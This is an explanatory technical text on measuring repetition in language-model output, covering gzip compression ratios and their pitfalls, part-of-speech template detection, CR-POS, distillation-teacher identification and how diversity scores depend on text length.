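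The program's settings affect how thoroughly it searches for repeated text. Before writing a reference, it may check whether a match that starts one byte later would be longer. To save time, it also checks only a limited number of earlier passages, so it can miss the longest match. The same text can therefore compress to slightly different sizes, and anyone publishing a ratio should also report the program and compression level.

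### Short codes for frequent symbols

The other technique, Huffman coding, gives frequent symbols short codes and rare symbols long ones. One of Deutsch's examples uses the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 for four symbols. Suppose a text consists of four e's, two t's, an a and an o. With these codes, the e's take 4 bits in total, the t's take 4, and the a and the o take 3 each, which adds up to 14 bits. Codes of equal length would need 2 bits for each of the eight letters, or 16 bits. No code is the beginning of another, so the program can decode the text without separators between codes.

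DEFLATE applies Huffman coding to both literals and references. Some letters are much more common than others in English, so this step shrinks any English text, even if no phrase repeats. Short matches such as "the " and "ing " shrink it further. Deutsch says English text usually compresses by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Most of a CR of 2.4 therefore comes from ordinary spelling and common words, and a few stock phrases can change it only a little.

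### Two lines worked by hand

Take the lines about the town and the forest, each followed by a newline. They are 29 and 31 bytes long. DEFLATE lets a program build its own Huffman codes or use a fixed set from the specification. With the fixed set, every letter, space and newline in these lines costs 8 bits, so literals save nothing and the whole saving comes from the references:

| Text | Output | Bits |
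|---|---|---|
| the whole town line and its newline | 29 literals | 232 |
| "the quiet " | reference (10, 29) | 15 |
| "forest" | 6 literals | 48 |
| " held a secret" and its newline | reference (15, 31) | 16 |

No three-byte sequence repeats within the town line, so gzip stores all of it as literals. The forest line starts 29 bytes after the start of the town line and has the same first ten bytes, so gzip replaces those bytes with the reference (10, 29). "Forest" is two letters longer than "town", so the distance for the rest of the line is 31. Of the 15 bits for the first reference, 7 give the length, 5 give the range containing the distance (25 to 32), and 3 give the exact distance. The forest line takes 79 bits, compared with 248 uncompressed.

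The harbour line adds only another 73 bits. The reference for the end of the forest line now covers 25 bytes instead of 15, because "the quiet " follows the newline again. gzip then writes the seven letters of "harbour" and a reference (15, 32).

gzip finds the repetition that 4-gram scores miss in these lines, because its matches can stop just before the word that changes and start again just after it.

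### Which way the ratio points

Some people instead divide the compressed size by the original size, so a lower value means more repetition. Software Heritage's *Compression ratio*, a page about a large archive of source code, gives its gzip result both ways, as 45.53% (compressed size over original size) and 2.20:1 (original over compressed).

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* mixes the two. Its text twice describes the ratio as compressed size over original size, but its formula divides original size by compressed size. Only the formula fits its results, which are all above 1, and its statement that high ratios imply more redundancy. The appendix of the SPA paper by Tang and colleagues also has the direction backwards.

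The values usually show which way a paper calculated the ratio. Compression makes ordinary text smaller, so values above 1 mean original size divided by compressed size, and values between 0 and 1, or percentages below 100, mean the reverse. This test can fail for very short texts, because gzip can make a single sentence larger, which puts original size divided by compressed size below 1.

The same table also gives self-repetition scores, which are 8.2 for SEAL, the rival method with a CR of 19.2, and 4.8 for SPA. These scores agree with the CRs only if a higher CR means more repetition, so the appendix must be wrong. Anyone who has the code can also check by running it on one sentence repeated a hundred times and seeing whether the CR goes up or down.

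The documentation of *diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2025), the software package that accompanies *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, correctly describes text with a higher compression ratio as more repetitive. However, it describes text with a higher self-repetition score as more diverse, which contradicts the formula in the paper.

A single value can be converted from one convention to the other by taking its reciprocal, but this doesn't work for averages. For example, ratios of 2 and 4 average 3. As fractions they are 0.50 and 0.25, which average 0.375, and the reciprocal of 0.375 is 2.67, not 3. The SPA figures are averages over five articles, so converting them exactly would require the value for each article.

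### What the window leaves out

gzip misses any repeat that lies more than 32,768 bytes back. English takes about 6 bytes per word, including the space, so the window holds about 5,460 words. A thousand identical 300-word answers would push the CR well above 100, because one short reference can replace 258 bytes. If the identical answers were 6,000 words long, each copy would begin about 36,000 bytes after the previous one, and gzip would not detect the copying at all.

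The number of texts that fit in the window depends on their length. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, GPT-4's news summaries average 55 words and the original articles about 450, so the window holds roughly 100 summaries but 12 articles. Salkar and colleagues found a stock phrase about "the results of an investigation" in about one in eighty model-written summaries. If texts containing a phrase this common are scattered at random, the chance that at least one of the previous k texts contains it is 1 − (79/80)^k. This is about 71% for the summaries and 14% for the articles. gzip would therefore miss most repeats of the phrase in the articles, even if the phrase were equally common in both sets.

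The order of the texts also affects CR. Suppose a model gives fifty answers to each of a hundred prompts, and each answer is 300 words long. If the file is sorted by prompt, the window holds the previous 18 answers, nearly all of them to the same prompt, and gzip picks up the wording they share. If the file cycles through the prompts one answer at a time, the previous answer to the same prompt is about 180,000 bytes back, outside the window, so gzip finds almost none of this repetition. The sorted file therefore has the higher CR, even though both files contain the same texts.

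The window also affects smaller experiments. Tang and colleagues compressed 105 rewritings of each article. At 100 words each, the rewritings total about 63,000 bytes, nearly twice the window, so gzip could compare each one with only about the previous 54. Their order could therefore affect differences as small as the one between SPA and Active Reading.

### Shuffling, blocks and other compressors

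Shuffling the texts before compression prevents an accidental order from favouring one system. If the CR barely changes across several shuffles, the order has little effect on the comparison. Shuffling doesn't enlarge the window, though, and in a large set it moves similar answers apart, so the CR of a file sorted by prompt will usually fall.

Another option is to cut the shuffled text into equal blocks smaller than 32 KB, compress each block separately and average the results. gzip can then match any two passages in a block, and every system is scored on the same amount of text at a time. However, gzip no longer finds repeats between blocks. Each block also starts with no earlier text to refer back to, so the CR is lower than for one long file. Block scores are only comparable with scores from blocks of the same size.

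A compressor with a larger window, such as xz, addresses the limit directly. Its method, LZMA, also replaces repeats with references but can reach much further back. With a window larger than the file, xz can find a repeat anywhere in the set, so the order of the texts matters much less, but it is slower than gzip. *Benchmarking compression programs* (MaskRay, 2025) places LZMA and bzip2 in a group with high compression and low speed, and zlib, a library that implements DEFLATE, in the middle on both counts.

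The *diversity* package can calculate the compression ratio (CR) with any of three compressors, named "gzip", "bz2" and "lzma" in its options. A stronger compressor gives a higher CR for the same text, so values from different compressors aren't comparable. If two systems change rank between gzip and LZMA, a likely reason is repetition between distant parts of the text.

### Small samples

Every gzip file contains some bytes that have nothing to do with the text. According to Deutsch (1996), in *GZIP file format specification version 4.3*, there is a header of at least 10 bytes and a trailer of 8, which holds a checksum and the size of the original. If the program stores the file name, that adds more. These 18 bytes pull the CR down, especially for short or very repetitive texts:

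| Size of the text | CR if it would be 2.5 without the 18 bytes | CR if it would be 20 without them |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bytes | 2.04 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 bytes | 2.39 | 14.7 |
| 10,000 bytes | 2.49 | 19.3 |
| 100,000 bytes | 2.50 | 19.9 |

For the town and forest lines, the 311 bits in the earlier table plus 10 bits to mark the start and end of the block round up to 41 bytes. The header and trailer bring the total to 59 bytes for 60 bytes of text. The CR is therefore 1.02, which would suggest almost no repetition, although the two lines are nearly identical.

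Short texts also compress badly because gzip has little earlier text to refer to, and because any Huffman codes it builds for the text take up space in the file. The page for an older release of *diversity* gives an example with three short texts, about 560 characters in total. All three begin with "I enjoy walking with my cute dog", yet their CR is 1.641, far below the 2.28 of the journalists' summaries. Anyone who compared these two CRs would conclude that the three texts were much more varied than the summaries. Subtracting the 18 bytes would only raise the CR of the three texts to about 1.7.

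For the same reason, gzip is a poor tool for scoring single answers. It works better on tens of thousands of bytes.

### Spelling, markup and meaning

gzip compares bytes, so it misses paraphrases just as word-based scores do: "Play the music" and "Start a song" don't share a single run of three bytes. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* also compresses the part-of-speech tags of a text in place of its words, which can reveal repeated grammar but not repeated ideas.

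Conversely, gzip counts repetition that a reader would hardly notice. If each item in a list on a web page has 40 bytes of prose that compress to 16 bytes, the prose has a CR of 2.5. The tags that close one item and open the next add 10 bytes, which gzip replaces with a reference of about 2 bytes to the previous pair of tags. The CR rises to 50/18, or 2.78, without any change in the prose. This increase is larger than the difference in CR between GPT-4's summaries and the journalists'. Bullet marks, headings and the field names in structured data have the same effect.

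Comparisons between languages are also unreliable. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte and a Russian letter takes two. The first byte of a Russian letter nearly always has one of only two values, so it compresses very well. Russian text can therefore have a higher CR than English text even if the writer repeats nothing. The extra bytes also mean that fewer Russian words fit in the window.

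Differences in capitalization and word endings affect a gzip score less than a word-based score. Gzip can still match the "walk" in "walked" and "walking", and the "he" in "The" and "the" along with any identical text that follows.

### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

Information theory explains how far any compressor could go. If a source produces symbols independently of each other, with fixed probabilities p, its entropy is

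H = Σ p log₂(1/p),

the lowest average number of bits per symbol that any code can achieve. In the example with the eight letters, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the entropy is 1.75 bits. The Huffman code used 14 bits for eight letters, which is exactly 1.75 bits each.

In real text, each word depends on the words before it, and the corresponding quantity is the entropy rate, the average number of bits per symbol when the code can use everything that came before. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) note in *LZ Penalty* that LZ77 approaches the entropy rate of any source with stable statistics as the text gets longer. This result assumes that the window grows with the text, but gzip's window is fixed at 32 KB. A set of model answers on a hundred different topics also lacks stable statistics.

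gzip therefore uses more bits than necessary. A program that predicts the next word can encode it in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to that word, so a word with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits. Any language model can serve as a compressor in this way. A good one compresses English better than gzip because it uses grammar and facts, while gzip only uses earlier strings of bytes.

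The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is defined for a single text and needs no probabilities. No algorithm can compute it for every text, but the combined length of a compressed file and its decompressor is an upper bound, because together they form a program that prints the text. A better compressor might always lower that bound.

The bound can be far from the true value. A short program can print the first million digits of pi, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small. But a compressor that finds no pattern in the digits needs log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits per digit, compared with 8 in the original file, so its CR can't exceed about 2.4. By this measure, the digits look about as repetitive as a set of news summaries. A low CR means that gzip found few repeated strings, but the text may have other regularities.

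No compressor can shrink every file. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have to share a compressed version. When DEFLATE can't shrink a block, it can store the block unchanged, which adds at most 5 bytes per 32 KB, according to Deutsch.

### The same matching while a model writes

Ginart and colleagues at Salesforce use LZ77 matching to prevent repetition while a model is generating text. They worked with reasoning models that tend to get stuck in loops at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token. Two standard remedies lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, either by a fixed amount (the repetition penalty) or in proportion to how often they appear (the frequency penalty). Over several thousand tokens of reasoning, the frequency penalty eventually suppresses even spaces and full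 stops, and the text becomes incoherent.

The LZ penalty targets repeated sequences instead of single tokens. At every step, it takes the latest 32 tokens and searches for a match in the 512 tokens before them. It then calculates how many bits each possible next token would add to the compressed text, and adds a multiple of that number to the token's score. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the adjustment is +17 for a token that doesn't occur in the window and −5 for one that would complete a repeat of 32 tokens. The experiments multiplied these numbers by 0.15, which reduces the gap between them from 22 to 3.3. A gap of 3.3 multiplies the new token's probability relative to the repeated one by about 27. For a token that has occurred but wouldn't continue a repeat, the adjustment depends on how recently it occurred.

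Ginart and colleagues tested two models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B, on difficult mathematics and science questions, with five runs each. Up to about 4% of the answers at low temperatures still got stuck with the repetition penalty, but practically none did with the LZ penalty, and accuracy did not drop. Tokens per second fell by 0.03% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by 0.55% for one with 1.5 billion. The strength of 0.15 came from a small search over nearby values, so another model might need a different one.

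The penalty only acts on repetition within an answer, because its window doesn't include the model's other answers. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, so a thousand answers could be identical even if none of them contains a loop.

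## Finding sentence templates with part-of-speech tags

N-gram counts and gzip detect only repeated strings, so they miss a sentence pattern that a model fills with new words each time. Replacing each word with its part-of-speech tag makes such patterns countable. The usual tags for English are the 36 from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that linguists annotated by hand. The tags include DT for determiners such as "the" and "a", JJ for adjectives, NN for singular nouns and VBD for past-tense verbs. With these tags, each of the three lines about the town, the forest and the harbour becomes DT JJ NN VBD DT NN.

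The lines contain nine 4-grams of words, all different. They also contain nine 4-grams of tags, but only three different ones: DT JJ NN VBD, JJ NN VBD DT and NN VBD DT NN. N-gram diversity, counted inside the lines, shows the contrast at every length:

| n | Words | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/18 = 0.44 | 4/18 = 0.22 |
| 2 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 5/15 = 0.33 |
| 3 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| 4 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
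| Sum | 2.88 | 1.22 |

A template is a tag sequence that recurs across texts, whatever words fill it. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) give the example of "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class". Both phrases are tagged DT JJ NN IN DT JJ NN (IN stands for a preposition), but the only word they share is "a".

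### Extracting the patterns

The procedure has five steps:

1. Tag every word in every text.
2. List all runs of n tags and count how many texts contain each.
3. Discard the runs that occur in too few texts.
4. Rank the rest by frequency and keep the top of the list.
5. Look up the words behind each run and read them.

The last step is necessary because the tags don't show whether a pattern is a stock phrase. In a sample from Shaib and colleagues, one template matched "diced into perfect cubes", "minced into fine fragments" and "groaned on rusty hinges". The first two look like a habit of recipe writing, while the third probably matches by coincidence.

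In the *diversity* package, the function `extract_patterns` carries out all the steps except the reading. By default it takes runs of five tags and returns the 100 most frequent, each with the text that matches it. According to *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, a run counts as a pattern only if it occurs in more than two texts. The three example lines are just enough to meet this condition and should give two patterns. The function `match_patterns` takes one text and the list of patterns, and returns every pattern in that text with the matching words.

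In a collection of 50,000 texts, thousands of runs would meet the minimum of three texts, so only the limit of 100 would determine which are selected. Shaib and colleagues define a template more generally, as a sequence that repeats at least τ times in the corpus, and choose τ based on the sample size. Their definition also counts repeats within one text, which the package's rule excludes.

### CR-POS

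CR-POS is the compression ratio of the texts after every word is replaced by its part-of-speech tag, so a higher value means more repetitive grammar. It does not require choosing a pattern length or a threshold.

CR-POS values are much higher than plain compression ratios. The journalists' summaries, for example, have a CR of 2.28 and a CR-POS of 5.33. Most of this gap arises because there are only a few dozen tags but tens of thousands of words, not because of templates. A tag and the space after it take about 3.6 bytes on average, or 29 bits. If all 36 tags were equally likely, a perfect code would need only log₂ 36 = 5.2 bits for each. Even tags in random order could therefore be compressed by a factor of 5.6, though gzip would achieve slightly less. A CR-POS is comparable only with another CR-POS from the same tag set.

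Tags are also shorter than words, so gzip's 32 KB window holds about 9,000 tags but only about 5,460 words. CR-POS can therefore detect repeats that are somewhat further apart.

### How often models and people use templates

Shaib and colleagues tested eight open-weight models from the OLMo, Mistral, Llama and Alpaca families, along with GPT-4o. Each model summarised film reviews, news articles and the evidence on medical treatments. For each source of text, the researchers took a sample of 500 and looked for templates of six tags. They report two scores besides CR-POS:

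template rate = texts with at least one template / all texts

templates per token = average number of templates per text / average number of words per text

With patterns of four tags, each of the three example lines has three templates in six words, so the template rate is 1 and there are 0.5 templates per token. Higher values of both scores mean more repetition.

| Summaries | Average words | Template rate | Templates per token |
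|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, people | 25 | 46.4% | 0.040 |
| Film reviews, nine models | 93 to 204 | 89.2% to 99.6% | 0.041 to 0.151 |
| News, people | 58 | 36.0% | 0.013 |
| News, nine models | 133 to 177 | 83.2% to 97.4% | 0.024 to 0.042 |
| Medical evidence, people | 74 | 83.3% | 0.049 |
| Medical evidence, nine models | 70 to 561 | 67.0% to 99.7% | 0.011 to 0.052 |

The template rates exaggerate the difference between models and people, because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. Counting templates per token corrects for most of this. Every model still scores at least 1.8 times as high as the journalists on news, but only two of the nine models score higher than people on medical evidence.

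On film reviews, OLMo and GPT-4o (both 0.041 templates per word) and Mistral (0.043) score only slightly higher than people (0.040), so these results don't show that the three models use more templates than people on this task. Dividing by word count also doesn't fully correct for length. A run of six tags can start at 20 places in a 25-word human summary, or 0.80 per word, compared with 0.97 per word in OLMo's 194-word summaries. Per starting place, people score 0.050 and OLMo 0.042. But the human sample contains far less text, so more of its 100 most common patterns are there by chance, which inflates the human score.

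Random sampling didn't remove the templates. For OLMo's film summaries, the template rate stayed between 95.8% and 97.8% across a range of sampling settings. Adding "and be creative" to the instruction "Write a short summary" changed the rate by less than three percentage points for every model, and GPT-4o's rose from 97.0% to 99.6%.

CR-POS and the template scores sometimes disagree. CR-POS on film summaries fell from 6.87 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 to 6.36 for the 70-billion-parameter version, while templates per token rose from 0.047 to 0.123. CR-POS reflects all the grammar in the text, but the template scores cover only the 100 most common patterns, so they can diverge when a model varies most of its sentences but still relies heavily on a few constructions.

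In the study, OLMo produced the same text every time when given an empty prompt at temperature zero, giving a CR-POS of 702.8.

### Tracing templates to the training data

OLMo's developers published its pretraining data, a collection called Dolma, so Shaib and colleagues could look for the model's templates there. They tagged a random 10 billion tokens of Dolma and listed the 50,000 most common runs of six tags. The list contained 75% of OLMo's templates, but only 34% of randomly chosen runs that weren't templates. The templates also ranked much higher on the list, with a median rank of about 338 compared with 9,651. (The paper's abstract gives 76% and 35% and describes the lower figure as human-authored text, but the experiment compared templates with non-templates.)

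They also measured OLMo's perplexity on the wording of its templates at different stages of training. Perplexity is lower for text the model predicts better. At the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, average perplexity was about 200 for templates and 500 for other sequences. Shaib and colleagues conclude that models learn templates early in pretraining, not in post-training.

The evidence shows that most of the constructions didn't originate in later training, but it is weaker evidence about why OLMo uses them so often. Templates are frequent sequences by definition, and a sequence that is frequent in English will be frequent in almost any large English collection. Later training could also have increased the use of patterns the model had already learned. Comparing OLMo's template rates before and after instruction training would test whether it did.

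Tags also reveal near-copies of training text. When Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo the start of passages that recur in Dolma, 5.3% of the continuations matched the original word for word, and 6.4% had the same sequence of tags. The additional matches often replaced the original words with synonyms or different numbers, such as "timid, recursive" for "shy, redundant".

### Identifying a model's teacher

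Developers often train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) asked in *Who Taught You That?* whether the student's writing reveals which teacher it had. This matters to companies whose terms of service forbid distillation.

The researchers trained GPT-2 students on text from five teachers: two Llama 3 models, Mistral, Mixtral and Gemma 2. They took the 50 most common sequences of four part-of-speech tags in the teachers' output and trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by the sequences in its text. They then used the classifier to identify each student's teacher from the student's text. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

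| Task | Tag patterns | Word n-grams |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Medical summaries | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Film review summaries | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| CommonsenseQA (questions) | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| OpenbookQA (questions) | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| QuaRel (questions) | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The paper's running text gives slightly different accuracies for three of these tasks, but their order is the same. Simpler approaches did much worse. Direct similarity between the student's and the teacher's texts was almost useless, and the student's text wasn't consistently the most predictable to its true teacher.

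The results suggest that a model's characteristic constructions carry over to a much smaller student model. But tag patterns have only a modest advantage over word n-grams, and with at most 200 test texts per model, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The method also assumes that the teacher is one of the five candidates. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that further training or multiple teachers could make the teacher harder to identify.

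### Templates longer than a sentence

Two stories can follow the same outline without sharing any sentence pattern. Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *QUDsim*, compare texts by the questions that their parts answer. The name comes from "questions under discussion", a theory in linguistics that treats a text as a series of answers to unstated questions. GPT-4o does the reading:

1. Split each text into segments that each cover one topic.
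2. Rewrite each segment without names, places and other details.
3. Write one or two general questions that the segment answers, such as "What legacy did the individual leave behind?"
4. For each question from text S, find all the sentences in text T that answer it.
5. Score how well each segment of S matches each segment of T.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 from T to S, and combine the two scores.

For segment i of S and segment j of T, the score in one direction is

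sim(Sᵢ → Tⱼ) = (1/|Qᵢ|) × Σ |A_q ∩ Tⱼ| / |A_q|, over all questions q in Qᵢ,

where Qᵢ is the set of questions from segment i and A_q is the set of sentences in T that answer q. Suppose a segment has two questions. Four sentences in T answer one of them, three of which are in segment j, and two sentences answer the other, one of which is in segment j. The score is (3/4 + 1/2)/2 = 0.625. If the score in the opposite direction is 0.25, the harmonic mean of the two is 0.36, closer to the lower score. The experiments treat segments as matching above 0.20, but the *diversity* package has a default threshold of 0.5, so this pair would match in the paper and not in the package.

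One writing prompt was for a story in which the head of NASA tells the incoming president why the flat Earth is a secret. Gemini wrote a tense office scene in which the secret prevents mass panic and becomes the president's burden. When the prompt was changed to put the Earth at the centre of the solar system, Gemini wrote nearly the same scene. GPT-4o's flat-Earth story also had this outline, although it wasn't in the prompt. A human writer turned the idea into a prank that NASA officials play on every new president.

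Namuduri and colleagues had human examples for only two kinds of text, obituaries and stories. In these, they found that texts by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were generally more similar in structure to each other than to human texts. Pairs of texts by two different models had on average 0.8 to 1.2 places where two consecutive segments matched, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for pairs of one model text and one human text. The ranges overlap because Claude's texts had slightly more matches with human texts (0.9) than with Gemini's (0.8).

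Only ten of the texts were written by humans, and they averaged 1,216 words, compared with 355 to 510 for the models' texts. A ten-segment text has more segments that a six-segment text can't match, so length may explain some of the gap.

To validate the score, linguistics students marked which segments matched in 3,584 pairs. QUDsim's matches were somewhat closer to theirs (F1 of 0.38) than those from an embedding similarity (0.29). F1 is 1 if a method finds all the right matches and no wrong ones. Prompting the smaller model GPT-4o-mini to rate the similarity gave 0.36. The students marked matches by answering QUDsim's own questions, which favoured QUDsim, so its small lead over GPT-4o-mini isn't convincing.

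*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) finds fixed outlines in supportive replies. It labels the parts of each reply by tactic, such as paraphrasing the person's message or validating their feelings, and then searches for recurring sequences of tactics. Longer sequences cover a smaller share of replies, but the share falls more slowly for models than for people. The result held on a second dataset that was not used to choose the sequences.

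### Where tag patterns mislead

A tagger sometimes assigns the wrong tag. If it tags "quiet" in the harbour line as a noun, the line becomes DT NN NN VBD DT NN, and only one of its three 4-grams still matches the other lines. The other two patterns no longer occur in more than two texts, so they don't count as templates. Shaib and colleagues assume that common templates are frequent enough to outweigh such errors, but warn that text in another language causes more of them. Comparisons are safest when all texts are tagged with the same tagger. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* computes CR-POS with NLTK's tagger, whereas Shaib and colleagues extract templates with spaCy's.

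The tag set determines which sentences look alike. Penn tags distinguish "held" (VBD) from "holds" (VBZ). If the harbour line were in the present tense, it would share no tag 4-gram with the other two, because every 4-gram in a six-word line includes the fourth word. A set with a single tag for all verbs would make all three lines match again, but it would also match many sentences that a reader would never connect.

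Short patterns mostly capture ordinary English. Any writer produces the pattern DT NN IN DT NN, as in "the end of the road", without having a stock phrase in mind. On the medical summaries, the difference between models and people appeared only in patterns of six or more tags.

A high score may only mean that the writer followed the rules of a genre. In the table, 83.3% of the human medical summaries contain a template, but these summaries come from Cochrane, whose guidelines prescribe how to write a review. Obituaries also have a fixed form, since they have to cover a life, a career and a death.

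Both the template study and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* use only English text. In a language with freer word order, the same construction can appear as several tag sequences, so a template count would probably understate the repetition, and scores from different languages aren't comparable.

### Using human text as a baseline

A high CR-POS doesn't reliably indicate machine writing. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) found relatively high CR-POS values for human texts, although human texts were the most syntactically diverse on average by another score in the same paper.

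Pinna's *Constance and variability* describes how corpus linguists separate ordinary grammar from the habits of a particular kind of text. They compare how often each tag pattern occurs in a sample and in a reference collection, then examine only the patterns whose frequencies differ significantly. For a language model, the reference collection should be human-written texts on the same prompts, matched in number and length.

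The pattern JJ NN CC JJ NN (CC is a conjunction such as "and") occurred in 83 of OLMo's 500 film summaries. If it also occurred in about 80 of 500 comparable human summaries, it would be part of how people write about films. If it occurred in only 30, the difference would be about five standard errors, which is good evidence that OLMo overuses it. Testing 100 patterns at the usual 5% level would produce about five false positives even if none truly differed, so testing many patterns requires a stricter threshold.

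The template rates in the table can't be used for this comparison, because each source has its own list of templates. The package's `template_rate` function accepts a list from another source, so it can also measure how often people use the model's templates. The list should come from one half of the model's texts, and the model's rate should be measured on the other half. Otherwise, patterns that were frequent in the sample by chance will make the model look more repetitive than it is.

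In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) matched the content closely by giving models the opening of a Wikipedia or news article and having them write the rest. They compared features such as the depth of each sentence's grammatical tree with those of the original article. On most features, the models' sentences varied less than the human ones and included fewer extreme cases. The difference is hard to attribute to genre because both versions have the same genre.

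Comparison with unrelated text can also show whether a writer is echoing the preceding passage. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) found that instruction-tuned Llama models shared more grammar with the preceding passage than people did. Much of that overlap also appeared with a random passage, so the models were using the same constructions everywhere, not echoing more than people.

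The number of human writers also affects the baseline. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that human authors differed more in grammar from each other than from a model. Five hundred summaries by many journalists therefore include variety between writers as well as within each writer's work. They are the right baseline for testing whether readers will see less variety if one model replaces all the journalists. Testing whether a model repeats itself more than a single writer does requires many texts by the same writer.

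## How the word-based scores compare, and what text length does to them

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, first posted in 2024 and published in December 2025, computes nine scores on the same texts, which shows how far the scores agree. Six models summarised the same 1,000 news articles, 500 drawn from CNN/Daily Mail (CNN below) and 500 from XSUM. The paper also scores the articles themselves, the first three sentences of each article, and the reference summaries written by journalists. The models date from 2023 or shortly before, so the results are useful for comparing the scores but are weak evidence about current systems.

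In these results for CNN, higher values mean more repetition in the columns from CR to Self-BLEU and more diversity in the last three columns.

| Texts | Words | CR | CR-POS | Self-repetition | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Self-BLEU | n-gram diversity | MATTR | HD-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 452 | 2.615 | 5.544 | 6.216 | 0.118 | 0.696 | 0.003 | 2.637 | 0.837 | 0.896 |
| First three sentences | 76 | 2.369 | 5.497 | 4.276 | 0.105 | 0.686 | 0 | 3.041 | 0.856 | 0.892 |
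| Reference summaries | 52 | 2.277 | 5.330 | 3.842 | 0.074 | 0.683 | 0 | 3.164 | 0.875 | 0.919 |
| StableLM | 133 | 2.724 | 5.940 | 4.940 | 0.126 | 0.689 | 0.002 | 2.673 | 0.792 | 0.867 |
| Mistral | 115 | 2.499 | 5.621 | 4.688 | 0.123 | 0.697 | 0.036 | 2.926 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.543 | 5.684 | 4.159 | 0.125 | 0.694 | 0.001 | 2.874 | 0.820 | 0.873 |
| StableBeluga | 91 | 2.452 | 5.644 | 4.467 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.047 | 3.028 | 0.846 | 0.889 |
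| FlanT5 | 64 | 2.453 | 5.608 | 3.608 | 0.084 | 0.667 | 0 | 2.939 | 0.833 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.361 | 5.463 | 3.909 | 0.098 | 0.684 | 0.001 | 3.124 | 0.853 | 0.891 |

### Longer texts look less diverse

The full articles have a CR of 2.615 and their first three sentences have a CR of 2.369, although the writers and subjects are the same. The reference summaries are shorter still, at 52 words, and have a CR of 2.277. The full articles probably score higher because a long article keeps returning to the same names and subject, not because journalists write more repetitively at length. Gzip's limited window can't explain the difference, because even the 500 reference summaries would fill it almost five times over.

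StableLM has the highest CR, which the paper attributes to length because its summaries are also the longest. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the articles are more than three times as long as StableLM's summaries and have a lower CR.

FlanT5's summaries on XSUM can be compared fairly with the journalists' reference summaries because their average lengths are nearly equal (20.9 and 21.0 words). FlanT5's CR is 2.666, against 2.276 for the references. Its CR-POS is also higher (6.222 against 5.409) and its n-gram diversity is lower (2.743 against 3.211). FlanT5 is more repetitive than the references on seven of the nine scores. The exceptions are self-repetition and BERTScore, on which FlanT5 does slightly better.

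Self-repetition in these tables measures little besides text length. A text of L words has L − 3 overlapping 4-grams. If the software counts each text as a match for its own 4-grams, which the paper's formula excludes, then a text that shares no 4-grams with any other scores log(L − 2). This gives 2.95 for the XSUM references (published value 2.91), 3.91 for the CNN references (3.84) and 6.11 for the CNN articles (6.22). Such a close match is hard to explain otherwise, because under the paper's formula a 21-word summary, which has only 18 4-grams, would need about 17 matches in summaries of unrelated news to reach the published score.

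Llama-2 and FlanT5 fall well below this line on CNN, and their self-repetition scores make both look more diverse than some shorter human texts. Very uneven summary lengths would cause this, because the average of the logarithms of uneven lengths is lower than the logarithm of their average.

### Cutting texts to equal length

To control for length, the researchers cut all the texts for a given article to the length of the shortest one. The compression ratios changed as follows:

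| Texts | CNN, full | CNN, cut | XSUM, full | XSUM, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 2.615 | 2.268 | 2.511 | 2.162 |
| First three sentences | 2.369 | 2.274 | 2.316 | 2.179 |
| Reference summaries | 2.277 | 2.189 | 2.276 | 2.230 |
| StableLM | 2.724 | 2.393 | 2.745 | 2.342 |
| Mistral | 2.499 | 2.320 | 2.531 | 2.308 |
| Llama-2 | 2.543 | 2.960 | 2.634 | 2.345 |
| StableBeluga | 2.452 | 2.288 | 2.461 | 2.210 |
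| FlanT5 | 2.453 | 2.288 | 2.666 | 2.490 |
| GPT-4 | 2.361 | 2.287 | 2.394 | 2.213 |

On CNN, truncating the texts removes about three quarters of the CR gap between articles and references, and all six models still have higher CRs than the references. The paper describes the XSUM results as consistent with this, but GPT-4 and StableBeluga have slightly lower CRs than the references there. Their CRs are higher than those of the articles' opening words, so whether these two models seem more or less repetitive than human text depends on the human text chosen.

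Llama-2's CR on CNN rises from 2.543 to 2.960, and the paper doesn't explain why. A few badly garbled summaries or an error in the table seem more likely causes than most summaries beginning with the same phrase. A shared opening would raise the CR, but it would also push self-repetition far above Llama-2's 2.85.

Equal lengths also make self-repetition usable, because length then adds the same amount to every source's score. With texts truncated to the same length, the journalists' and GPT-4's summaries both score 2.76 on CNN, while Llama-2's score 2.85 and StableLM's score 2.88.

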